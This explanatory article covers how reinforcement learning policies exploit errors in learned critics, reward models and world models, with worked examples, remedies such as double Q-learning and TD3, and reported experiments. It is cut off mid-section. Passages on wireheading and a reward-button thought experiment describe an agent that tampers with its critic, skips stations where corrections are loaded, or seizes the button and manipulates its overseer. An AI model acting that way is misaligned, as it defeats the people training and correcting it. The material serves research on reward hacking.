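# Policies that exploit or reshape their own learned critic during training

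## What a critic is and how a policy can gain from its errors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of a numerical score, the reward. Many of its methods train both a policy, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which learns to predict how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions guide the policy's training, which speeds up learning when rewards are delayed or rare. But the critic can be wrong, so a policy can get high predictions without doing the task, by reaching situations whose future reward the critic overestimates. In some settings, the policy's actions can also change the critic.

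A robot that delivers parcels in an office building can serve as an example. It collects a parcel in the mail room, takes the lift, drives along a corridor and stops at the recipient's door, where a scanner reads the parcel's label. The policy, or actor, turns the robot's sensor readings into its next move. The reward function provides the signal that training treats as ground truth, whether or not it captures what the designers want. Here it gives 1 point when the scanner reads the label and 0 at every other step. The critic, or value function, is a learned estimate of the future reward from a given state, such as being in the lift.

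Suppose the building's manager cares about more than scans, and rates some deliveries after watching them on video. She can't watch them all, so engineers train a network to predict her ratings and use its predictions in place of the scanner's point. That network is a reward model, a learned predictor of a judge's scores that stands in for the reward function. It estimates the rating that one delivery would get, whereas the critic estimates the sum of all the reward still to come. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar learned stand-in for the video game Minecraft. A single frame may not show whether an agent has achieved the goal "shear the sheep to obtain wool", so researchers trained a model on videos paired with text and used it to score how well the last few frames matched the goal. Critics and reward models are both evaluators, learned components whose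 scores train or steer a policy.

### Return, discounting and the temporal-difference update

The quantity that the critic estimates is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

In this sum, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours earlier rewards. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, an agent considers only the next reward. As a rough rule, γ = 1 − 1/T suits a horizon of about T steps, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead.

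The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onward when following the policy. If the robot needs one step for each leg of its trip and γ is 0.9, the corridor has a value of 1, the lift 0.9 and the mail room 0.81.

The robot does not start with these numbers. It could finish many trips, record the return from each state and take averages, which is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning instead corrects the estimate after every single step:

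V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the critic's current estimate for the state s that the robot has just left, r is the reward it got on the way, and s′ is the state it reached. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and the target r + γV(s′). The target has this form because the return from one step equals that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step. The next return isn't known yet, so the target uses the critic's estimate V(s′) instead.

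With α = 0.5 and every estimate at zero to begin with, the robot's first deliveries give these values:

| | Mail room | Lift | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 delivery | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With each trip, the value of the point earned at the door spreads back one more state. Training a critic on targets that contain its own estimates of later states is called bootstrapping. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives its main advantage as letting a robot learn from a trip it has not finished. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), bootstrapping methods also usually learn faster. However, errors spread back in the same way. If the critic overrates the corridor, the next pass through the lift copies part of that error into the lift's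 value, and a later trip carries it to the mail room.

The rewards reach the policy largely at second hand. Kämmerer (2019), in *On Policy Gradients*, sets out the division of labour: the actor uses observations of the environment only to decide on the next action, while the critic uses the rewards to improve its estimates. Training then makes the actions that the critic rates highly more probable. Formally, the policy's parameters θ move in the direction of the average of

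∇_θ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking that action there. The true Q is out of reach, as Kämmerer notes, so a learned estimate has to replace it. (One older method, REINFORCE, does without a learned critic: it plays out a whole episode and uses the returns that the policy actually received.)

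Many actor-critic systems use the temporal-difference error to train both the policy and the critic. The critic's update brings the error closer to zero. The policy's update makes an action more likely if the error that followed it was positive. A positive error means that, on the critic's estimate, the robot's prospects improved by more than expected. Apart from the reward for that step, this judgement depends entirely on V.

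### Two gaps

The critic's estimate, V(s), differs from the return that actually follows under the reward function. This estimation gap is distinct from the specification gap between the reward function and what the designers want, which here is the difference between the scanner's points and good service.

The first kind of error is in estimation. The building has a loading bay that the robot has never entered, and the critic, a neural network that generalises from places that look alike, gives the bay a value of 3, although no trip can earn more than 1. When the robot turns from the lift into the bay, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.9 = 1.8, so training pushes the policy towards the bay even though the robot has never earned a reward there. If the robot stays in the bay and gets no reward, the estimate falls, but slowly, because the target is computed from the same wrong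 estimate. The target is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so with α = 0.5 the first update lowers the value only to 2.85. After ten such updates it is about 1.8. A single Monte Carlo update at the end of a trip with no reward would have cut it from 3 to 1.5.

How much experience narrows the estimation gap depends on the type of critic. When the critic is a table with one entry per state and the policy stays fixed, temporal-difference learning converges to the correct values under suitable conditions. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that this guarantee does not hold for neural networks, whose estimates can diverge. Even a table's estimates improve only for states the robot visits.

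The specification gap behaves differently. Suppose the scanner gives a point for every reading and the trip does not end at the first one. The robot could wave the label back and forth in front of the scanner. If each pass takes one step, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, compared with 1 for scanning once and handing over the parcel. A perfectly accurate critic therefore gives waving ten times the value. More experience makes the problem worse, since a critic with less training might not have given waving a high value.

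Murphy describes a similar case, in which a soccer-playing agent gets extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The known remedy for this kind of bonus helps show how the two gaps differ. Designers can express a hint about which states are promising as a function Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. This changes the totals only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. For a table-based critic, it is equivalent to initializing the critic with Φ. A bad hint in this form is therefore an estimation error that experience corrects, whereas an arbitrary bonus added to the reward becomes part of the ground truth the critic learns.

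Once training treats a reward model's scores as the reward, the model's mistakes become errors in the reward specification. The critic will learn to predict the mistaken scores accurately. More driving cannot expose these mistakes, but new ratings from the manager can.

### Three routes to a better score

A policy can gain by finding an evaluator's errors, as in the loading bay example. A critic overestimates when it systematically scores the policy's chosen actions above their true value.

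A policy can also gain by shaping the data its evaluator learns from. The critic learns from the robot's trips, so a place the robot stops visiting keeps the last value the critic gave it. The policy can also influence a reward model that engineers retrain on new ratings. If the robot happens to drive slowly past the manager's desk and she sees it while in a generous mood, the next version of the reward model will learn from her ratings to favour slow drives past her desk. The robot's scores will then rise even though the parcels arrive no sooner.

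A policy can also gain by changing the critic or by protecting it from correction. If the critic's parameters are stored on a computer that the robot can reach, some of the robot's actions can alter them. If engineers load their corrections at a docking station, the robot can skip the station and keep a critic that overrates its behavior.

A policy can find errors and shape data without intending to or knowing anything about itself. Training nudges the policy's parameters towards whatever has scored well. The robot goes to the loading bay more often because a positive error followed its last visit, and the policy doesn't have to represent the critic or the critic's mistake. Much the same is true of the slow drives past the desk. Tampering can also begin by accident, if the robot bumps into a switch that resets the critic and the robot's scores go up. But to tamper deliberately, an agent needs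 a model of the world that includes its own evaluator. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes such an agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. A simple process keeps editing the agent's desires to match the reward signal, and an agent that learns of this process could come to help it or sabotage it.

### Wireheading and the reward button

Wireheading means getting a high score by controlling the scoring process instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. The word comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres through electrodes in their brains, and some kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst.

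Wireheading is only one way of gaming a reward. A robot would be wireheading if it opened the scanner's casing and made the circuit report a delivery, or if it wrote a large number into the memory where its reward is stored. The robot that waves a label at the scanner exploits a badly chosen rule, but the scanner still works as designed. The robot in the loading bay benefits from a bad estimate without tampering with the system that produces it.

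In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes gives a case that separates wanting a rewarded event from wanting the reward signal. He considers an agent whose reward function is wired to a physical button on a wall. The building's manager could train the delivery robot this way, pressing the button whenever she likes a delivery. Byrnes assumes that the agent can see the button and that it plans with a learned model of the world and a learned value function. He argues that after a few presses it will want the manager to press the button again, meaning that its learned values will give high scores to plans that end in a press. The press is conspicuous and comes just before the reward every time, so the learning process readily credits it. Such an agent would do useful work for a press, but if it became able to seize the button or manipulate the manager, it would probably do that instead. Byrnes calls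 the whole scheme a terrible plan.

Behind the wall, a wire runs from the button to the reward circuit, and shorting it would produce the same signal as pressing the button. On Byrnes's account, the agent need not want to short the wire, even if it understands how buttons work. One reason is that credit goes mainly to events slightly before the surprise, and the reward signal itself fits that timing poorly. Another is that once the press predicts the reward, the temporal-difference error is near zero, so no update remains to attach value to the wire. And when the agent considers a plan to break open the wall, it scores the plan with its current values (current-function evaluation), which favour pressing the button and give the wire no special value. But if the agent ever does short the wire, the reward will update its value function and it will want to do it again, much as a person may have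 no desire for an addictive drug until they first take it.

An obvious objection is that this leaves designers a very narrow range of intelligence to aim for. A dull agent would settle for a video of the button going down, a smarter one would insist on a real press, and a still smarter one might trace the wire to its own reward circuit and care about that instead. Byrnes replies that understanding a drug does not by itself make someone crave it. This is somewhat persuasive for an agent that plans ahead and can avoid triggering its reward circuit the first time, but less so for one that explores at random and may short the wire by chance. Byrnes argues from how the algorithm works and from human analogies, not from experiments, and claims only that the agent might or might not pursue the reward signal. He also distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, where higher reward is one desire among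 others, from a strong one, where it is the only desire, and he expects the weak form to be the more likely failure.

The manager, her button and the scanner are all outside the robot. An agent could instead have an internal judge, a model of an ideal observer whose predicted approval serves as reward. That model would also be a learned evaluator, open to all three routes. When can an agent take its reward from such a model without the model coming to predict approval for whatever the agent does?

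## How actor-critic training climbs the critic's errors

Actor-critic training favours the actions with the highest value estimates from the critic. An estimate can be high because the action is good or because the critic overestimates its value, so training favours overestimated actions even when the critic's errors average zero.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

Suppose the delivery robot can leave a lobby by ten routes, all worth 0. The critic's estimate for each route has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is right on average. The highest of the ten estimates, however, is on average about 1.54 above the route's true value. This overestimate averages 0.56 with two routes and 2.51 with a hundred.

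Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of learning to this effect. They analysed Q-learning, which has no separate policy. A critic Q(s, a) scores each action in each state, the agent mostly takes the top-scoring action, and each update moves the critic towards the target

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Thrun and Schwartz assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. If the next state offers n actions of equal true value, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. The bias is largest when actions tie like this, and zero when the best action leads by too much for any error to change the order. They expected the bias to be close to its largest in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and smaller in games, where few moves are good.

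Bootstrapping makes the bias grow. Suppose the robot faces ten tied routes at every step, never earns a reward, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose also that fresh, independent errors of the same size enter the estimates at every round of updates. If the estimates start a round too high by b, the next targets are too high by γ(b + 1.54). Starting from zero, the bias is 1.5 after one round, 15 after ten and 97 after a hundred. It levels off where b = γ(b + 1.54), which gives

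b = γ · 1.54 / (1 − γ) ≈ 152

With γ = 0.9 the limit would be only 14. These assumptions are harsh, because a real critic's errors usually shrink with training, real actions are rarely all equally good, and similar actions tend to have similar errors, so one is less likely to stand out. But the calculation shows why long horizons are dangerous. With little discounting, most of the old bias carries over into each update.

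Thrun and Schwartz saw something similar when they trained a simulated robot with five possible moves to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. At a discount factor of 0.98, learning failed completely, even with the function approximator that did best overall. With a weaker approximator, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

Random payoffs can produce such noise even without neural networks or other approximators. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt applied Q-learning to roulette with a plain table of values. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all with an average loss of 5.3 cents, or stop playing for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds in which it updated every action, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more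 slowly brought this down to about $9.60. The values were too high because taking the maximum turned the noise from the payoffs into a bias.

A simulation in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added normal noise with mean zero to the values used to compute the targets. Targets that used the maximum value over actions led to faster learning, but the estimates settled above the optimal values. Targets that averaged over the policy's own actions were less biased, because high and low errors can cancel in an average.

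### A policy that follows the critic's slope

When an action is a motor speed or a steering angle, a critic can't score every option and pick the best. Many actor-critic methods for such tasks shift the policy a little in the direction in which the critic's score rises. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014) introduced an update for policies that output a single action π(s) in each state. With φ for the policy's parameters and J for the average return, it reads

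∇_φ J = E_s [ ∇_a Q(s, a) at a = π(s) · ∇_φ π(s) ]

The first factor is the critic's slope, which is how fast the score would change if the action were slightly different. The second is how the action changes when the parameters do. Their product gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters so that the action moves toward a higher score. The slope comes from the learned critic, which again stands in for the true Q. The critic has more influence here than in the policy gradient of the previous section, which made actions more or less probable after the robot had tried them, because the slope depends on the critic's scores for neighbouring actions, even if the robot has never taken them.

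Suppose a robot drives down a corridor at speed a, and the true value of doing so is 1 − (a − 1)², which peaks at 1 when the speed is 1 metre per second. The policy already drives at that speed, and the critic scores it correctly. But the critic's slope there is wrong, because its estimate includes an error of 0.5(a − 1), which overrates faster driving and underrates slower driving by equal amounts. Following the critic's slope takes the policy to 1.25 metres per second, where the critic's score is 1.06 and the true value is 0.94. If the error had the opposite sign, the policy would slow to 0.75 metres per second, where the score and the true value would again be 1.06 and 0.94. With either sign, the policy moves to a speed that the critic overrates, and the robot does worse than before.

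Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give a general version of this argument. They compare two small steps of equal size from the same policy. One follows the learned critic's slope and leads to π_approx. The other follows the slope of the true value function, which nobody knows during training, and leads to π_true. If the steps are small enough, each policy does at least as well as its rival by the measure whose slope it followed:

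- the critic scores π_approx at least as high as π_true;
- the true value of π_true is at least as high as that of π_approx.

The critic's score for π_approx is at least its score for π_true. If the critic does not, on average, underestimate π_true, its score for π_true is at least that policy's true value, which is at least the true value of π_approx. Under this assumption, the critic's score for π_approx, the policy that training actually produces, is at least as high as that policy's true value.

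The assumption in the middle matters because a critic that already scores everything too low can offset the overestimate. The result also covers only one small step and allows the overestimate to be zero. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that the bias from each update may be tiny, but they worry that it builds up over many updates and that a feedback loop forms, in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next policy update reinforces that action.

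### Measuring the gap

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training DDPG, a widely used method built on the deterministic policy gradient, on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. At intervals over a million steps, they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. For comparison, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, starting from states in the robot's stored experience, and averaged the discounted returns. The critic's estimates were clearly too high on both robots.

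In another Hopper experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues tested the policy's role more directly. Critics like DDPG's normally compute their targets with a target network, a copy of the critic that is updated slowly to keep the targets steady. The experiment compared slow and fast copies, both with a fixed policy and with one that learned from the critic. With the fixed policy, the estimates converged similarly at every speed, though they were more volatile when the copy had no lag. When the policy also learned, fast copies made the estimates diverge wildly. Bootstrapping from a noisy critic became unstable only when the policy was also climbing the critic's estimates. The experiment used just one simulated robot, but it isolates the interaction that the theory describes.

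### When the critic is only a baseline

The critic's errors do much less harm if the policy learns from returns that the robot actually received and the critic only supplies a point of comparison. The update then follows the average of

∇_θ log π(a|s) · [G − V(s)]

where G is the observed return. Subtracting V(s) doesn't change the average update, because V(s) is the same for every action and the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1:

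Σ_a π(a|s) ∇_θ log π(a|s) V(s) = V(s) ∇_θ Σ_a π(a|s) = 0

A bad estimate in this role makes individual updates larger and noisier, so learning takes more trips, but it doesn't systematically push the policy towards overrated actions. In the loading-bay example, the robot would have subtracted the lift's value of 0.9 from the observed return of 0. It would then have used the result, −0.9, instead of the bootstrapped error of +1.8, and the update would have pushed the policy away from the action it had taken.

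Few current methods rely on observed returns alone. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, actor-critic methods usually replace the observed return with a bootstrapped target, which reduces variance but lets an inaccurate critic bias the policy. Popular methods such as A2C and PPO use a state-value critic V(s), whereas DDPG and its successors TD3 and SAC use an action-value critic Q(s, a). This difference affects how easily a policy can exploit the critic's errors. A state-value critic can still draw the policy towards an overrated state once the agent has reached it, but it gives no scores for untried actions that the policy could learn to maximise. However, methods that learn from observed returns are less efficient because they need fresh data from the current policy, while DDPG and its successors can keep learning from old data.

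### Two critics and a slower policy

The oldest remedy, van Hasselt's double Q-learning, trains two critics on separate experience. One critic picks the action and the other supplies its value for the target. In the lobby example, the first critic still picks the route with the highest of its ten estimates, but the second critic's error for that route is independent and averages zero, so the bias disappears. On the roulette task, double Q-learning came close to the correct values much sooner than Q-learning did.

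But when actions differ in value, this method can underestimate the best action's value. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and noise makes the first critic pick the worse one a fifth of the time. The second critic's rating of the chosen action will then average 0.8, below the best action's value of 1. Van Hasselt proved that this average never exceeds the best action's true value and is below it whenever the first critic might choose a worse action.

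Double Q-learning works well with neural networks when there are few actions. The common adaptation, Double DQN, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second critic. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, instead trained two value functions, each using the other in its targets. Across 57 Atari games, this reduced overestimation and improved aggregate scores relative to Double DQN.

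The same remedies were less effective in continuous control. Fujimoto and colleagues found that an actor-critic version of Double DQN overestimated about as much as DDPG, because the policy changes so slowly that the older copy of the critic nearly matches the current one. A version with two policies and two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated. Its critics learned from the same stored experience, and each was used to compute the other's targets, so their errors were not independent.

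Their own method is clipped double Q-learning, which uses the smaller of the two critics' scores:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

The TD3 algorithm trains two critics. For each stored transition, it adds a little random noise to the action the policy would choose in the next state. Over many updates, this noise averages the scores of nearby actions, which flattens narrow peaks that the policy could otherwise settle on. Target copies of both critics score the noisy action, and both critics train towards a target that includes the smaller score. The policy follows only the first critic's slope. It updates once for every two critic updates, so the critic has some time to reduce its error before the policy climbs again.

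In the lobby example, if the first critic picks among ten tied routes and the target uses the smaller of two independent estimates for the chosen route, the average error is −0.05, compared with +1.54 for a single critic. But if the robot has only one possible action, there is no choice to inflate the estimate, and the minimum still lowers it by 0.56 on average. Repeated at every round with γ = 0.99, under the same assumptions as before, that would make the values about 56 too low. With ten critics instead of two, the minimum would be too low by 1.54 at each round, the same size as the single critic's original overestimate.

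Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimation is much less harmful than overestimation, because the policy avoids actions with low scores and so doesn't spread the error through its own updates. This is a good argument about stability, but it is less reassuring about exploration, because an avoided action produces no new data and a good one can stay underrated. Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates also favours states where those estimates vary little, which makes updates safer but steers the policy away from unfamiliar states.

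Scores for different versions of the algorithm show how much each part helps. The scores are average returns late in training, over ten runs of a million steps each. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot, and Ant is a simulated robot with four legs.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| DDPG with new settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
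| New settings plus two-critic minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

Comparing full TD3 with the original DDPG overstates the benefit of correcting overestimation, because the new network design and training settings account for most of the gain on HalfCheetah. A fairer comparison removes only the minimum over the two critics from TD3. This cuts the score by about four-fifths on Ant and by a little under half on Hopper and Walker2d, but raises it slightly on HalfCheetah, so correcting overestimation does not always improve the score. Delaying policy updates has a smaller effect. It helps on Hopper and Ant and makes little difference on the other two. A longer delay would make the critic more accurate at each policy update, but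 Fujimoto and colleagues kept it at two critic updates per policy update because the critic updates only once per step, and a policy updated too rarely would hardly learn.

### Adjusting the pessimism

Later work confirms that no fixed amount of caution suits every task. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that TD3 can underestimate values, and reports that overestimation and underestimation each help in different environments. An optimistic critic leads the robot to explore places it might otherwise skip, which helps if mistakes there do little harm and the critic soon learns from them.

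One way to make caution adjustable is to train several critics and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The target then uses

Q_mean − β · Q_std

where Q_mean is the average of the critics' estimates, Q_std is their standard deviation and β sets the amount of pessimism. With two critics, β = 1 gives exactly the smaller estimate, so TD3 is a special case. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) supports this kind of correction with theory. If the critic's errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, there is a bound on the overestimation, and lowering the target according to a measure of the critic's variance is enough to control it.

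In *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2025), Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan work out when a given β does harm. They show that the critic's error follows the same kind of recursion as value, with the error at one state equal to the error introduced at that step plus the discounted error at the next. Subtracting β · Q_std helps when the average estimate is too high but makes the error worse when the estimate is already too low. A pessimistic critic can reach zero error only if the critics agree completely or β falls to zero, and on common benchmarks the disagreement never fully disappeared. In their experiments, a pessimistic algorithm did far better on a simulated humanoid, and an optimistic one did far better on Hopper.

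Several methods therefore learn β during training. They risk tuning it on the data that trained the critics, where the critics' errors look small. Nauman and colleagues set aside a small share of the robot's experience, never train the policy or the critics on it, and choose the β that makes the pessimistic targets match the critics' average estimates on those held-out steps. On 20 simulated walking and manipulation tasks, with ten runs of each, this method scored 48% above its baseline, a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), when the system trained lightly on each step of experience, and 27% above it when the system reused experience heavily. Running time rose by less than 4%.

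Those are large gains, though the method's inventors reported them. Reserving data hurts performance early on, and when half the experience was held out, the learner never fully caught up. A deeper limitation is that the held-out steps contain real rewards but no true values. The method assumes that the critics' average is right for actions the robot has already taken, so an error that all the critics share on those actions would also bias the test.

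Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, take the minimum of the critics' estimates and then subtract a penalty proportional to their disagreement. Averaged over six simulated robots, their best setting raised returns by 18.5% when added to TD3 and by 18.8% when added to SAC, although only the SAC result was statistically significant at that setting. On Ant, however, the setting that was best for SAC on average lowered its return from 6,300 to 4,500. The ranking of individual settings is uncertain, because each configuration had only five runs and returns varied very widely between them. The penalty also reduced disagreement between the critics, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since critics that learn from the same experience towards the same targets can all be wrong in the same way.

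### Actions missing from a fixed dataset

Engineers sometimes train a policy entirely from recorded experience because running an untrained robot would be dangerous or expensive. This removes the main check on the critic's errors. The critic learns from the recorded actions, but its targets include the score of the action the new policy would take next, and that action may not appear in the recordings.

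Suppose every recorded delivery goes from the mail room to the lift and then along the corridor. No robot in the data turned from the lift into the loading bay, but the critic still overrates the bay and scores that turn at 2.7, so the policy being trained comes to prefer it. The target for the mail room then becomes 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, compared with a true value of 0.81. More training on the same recordings won't correct this error, because none of them shows what happens in the bay.

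Remedies either keep the policy near the recorded actions or lower the critic's scores for other actions. TD3+BC does the first by adding a term to TD3's policy update that rewards imitating the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does the second by penalising high scores for actions outside the data. With either approach, the policy may miss a better action because nobody recorded it, and this can hurt performance more when the recorded actions are mediocre.

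Soffair and Katz compared several such methods on four simulated robots, with data from untrained, partly trained and near-expert policies. Adding CQL to TD3+BC raised the average score by 3.1% on data from untrained policies but lowered it by 22.5% on data from partly trained ones, where the score on the Ant robot fell by more than half. It also made training take about a fifth longer. Their own disagreement penalty raised the average score by up to 11.8% on data from untrained policies, 4.3% on data from partly trained ones and 6.5% on data from near-expert ones. Soffair and Katz chose the settings for the rival methods, which may partly explain CQL's poor result.

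The best penalty strength also varied with the data. The largest value tested did best with recordings from untrained policies, where many actions are unfamiliar, but the smallest did best with recordings from partly trained policies. In simulation, researchers can run each finished policy and keep the setting that scored highest. An engineer with only a fixed dataset can't do this without running a possibly bad policy on a real robot.

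### When new experience corrects the error

A robot that keeps gathering experience can correct an overestimate by acting on it, as it slowly does in the loading bay. Its overestimates are therefore less persistent than its underestimates.

New experience does not always correct the critic's errors quickly enough. In the roulette task, each target included 0.95 times the highest current estimate, so an inflated value largely sustained itself and the small real losses had little effect. A policy that follows the critic's gradient can also move on to a new error as soon as experience has removed the old one. Correction can outpace exploitation only if the critic learns faster than the policy changes, which is why TD3 delays policy updates. Thrun and Schwartz add that more data may not remove all of the bias, because an approximator with fixed capacity is likely to keep some error, and the maximum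 will continue to turn that error into bias.

Training on stored experience can also leave the critic's errors uncorrected. DDPG and TD3 update their critics on old transitions, but compute the targets using the action that the current policy would choose in the old next state. If the robot no longer visits that state, it never takes that action there and never collects the data that would correct the critic's score. The wrong score still spreads to earlier states through bootstrapping.

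When the critic underrates an action, the error is even harder to correct, because the policy is trained to favor actions the critic scores highly. Random exploration can help, but TD3's exploration noise only slightly varies the policy's chosen action. If the critic wrongly gives a low score to a very different action, the robot may never try anything close enough to it to learn that it was better.

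## Planning against a learned evaluator

The policies in the previous section reacted to the current state, and the critic influenced them only through training. Other agents choose what to do by generating several plans, scoring each with an evaluator and carrying out the highest-scoring one. A search over many plans can find one that the evaluator badly overrates, even if nothing like it occurred in training.

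### Propose, predict, score, keep the best

Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel to a fourth-floor office. One network proposes sequences of moves. A world model, which has learned how the environment responds to actions, predicts where each sequence leads. The critic scores the predicted outcomes, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, or only its first move before planning again. A commenter in the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* describes a common version of this loop, in which Monte Carlo tree search explores a tree of possible futures, mostly along the promising branches.

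With four possible moves at each of ten steps, the robot has 1,048,576 plans to choose from. If all were equally good and the critic's errors were like those in the lobby example, the critic would overrate its top-rated plan by about 4.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.54 if the robot considered only ten plans. The error grows this slowly only if none of the critic's errors are extreme. Suppose instead that one plan in 10,000 ends in the overrated loading bay. A robot that considers ten random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one and will then choose it over every real delivery.

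Nothing corrects the scores while the robot is planning. In temporal-difference learning, by contrast, every step provides a real reward and a real next state. The robot compares 100,000 scores with one another before it acts, then learns the true result of only the plan it carries out.

The world model also introduces errors. *DreamTest* (2026) explains how this happens in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience. In training, one part of the model infers the hidden state of the environment from real observations, while another learns to predict that state without seeing the current observation. When the agent imagines, only the second part runs, and each prediction builds on the one before. If each step had a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten steps of a ten-step prediction would be right only about 60% of the time.

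Some models get much worse when they run on their own output. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) tested whether four world models could predict how a room would look when a simulated agent returned to it during 512 steps of exploring a new world. Two of the four lost almost all of their ability to recall earlier rooms once their input included frames they had predicted themselves. A test that supplied real frames at every step would not have shown this loss.

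### A policy that exploited its own simulator

A policy can also train entirely inside a world model, without planning when it acts. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tried this in *World Models* with a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

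Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. These predictions were enough to make a playable imitation of the game. The policy was a linear function with 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted them by trying many settings and favouring those that survived longest in the imitation. The imitation also served as the evaluator, in place of a separate critic, because its predictions of death determined the score.

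In early experiments, the policy learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, the policy could find these tricks because the simulator was unreliable in situations unlike those in its training data, and because the policy received the simulator's internal state as input, which gave it more to manipulate than a player sees on the screen.

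Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator more random by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how widely its predictions vary. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested each over 100 episodes of the real game. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
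| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored almost perfectly in the simulator but slightly worse than random play in the real game. An engineer who chose the temperature by simulator score would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst result in the real game. The engineer could have learned that 1.15 was better only by testing the policies in the real game.

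These figures are weaker evidence of exploitation than they first appear. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the player did, so the policy did not have to discover a trick and learned nothing about dodging. The vanishing fireballs are the evidence that the policy found and used the simulator's mistakes, but Ha and Schmidhuber do not report how often they occurred. Randomness is still a sensible defence, because a trick that depends on a precise sequence of movements fails when the simulator responds a little differently each time. The noise in TD3 similarly flattens narrow peaks in the critic's scores. However, too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from.

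A follow-up paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), repeats the warning that a policy can easily find behaviour that looks good in the model but fails in the real environment. It also mentions that other researchers addressed this by starting the policy's training in a model and continuing it in the real environment. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeatedly running the policy in the real environment, retraining the model on what happened, and training the policy in the improved model. Dreamer agents work this way, and *Dream to Explore* (2021) notes that one of them, DreamerV2, reached human-level scores on Atari games with an actor and critic that learned from a world model. Learned simulators can therefore be useful despite their errors, at least where the agent can keep checking them easily and safely against the real environment.

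### How true score changes under optimisation pressure

The Doom experiment compared five policies, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve of how the true score changes with optimisation against an evaluator. They used language models that write responses to instructions, and a reward model that predicts which response a person would prefer.

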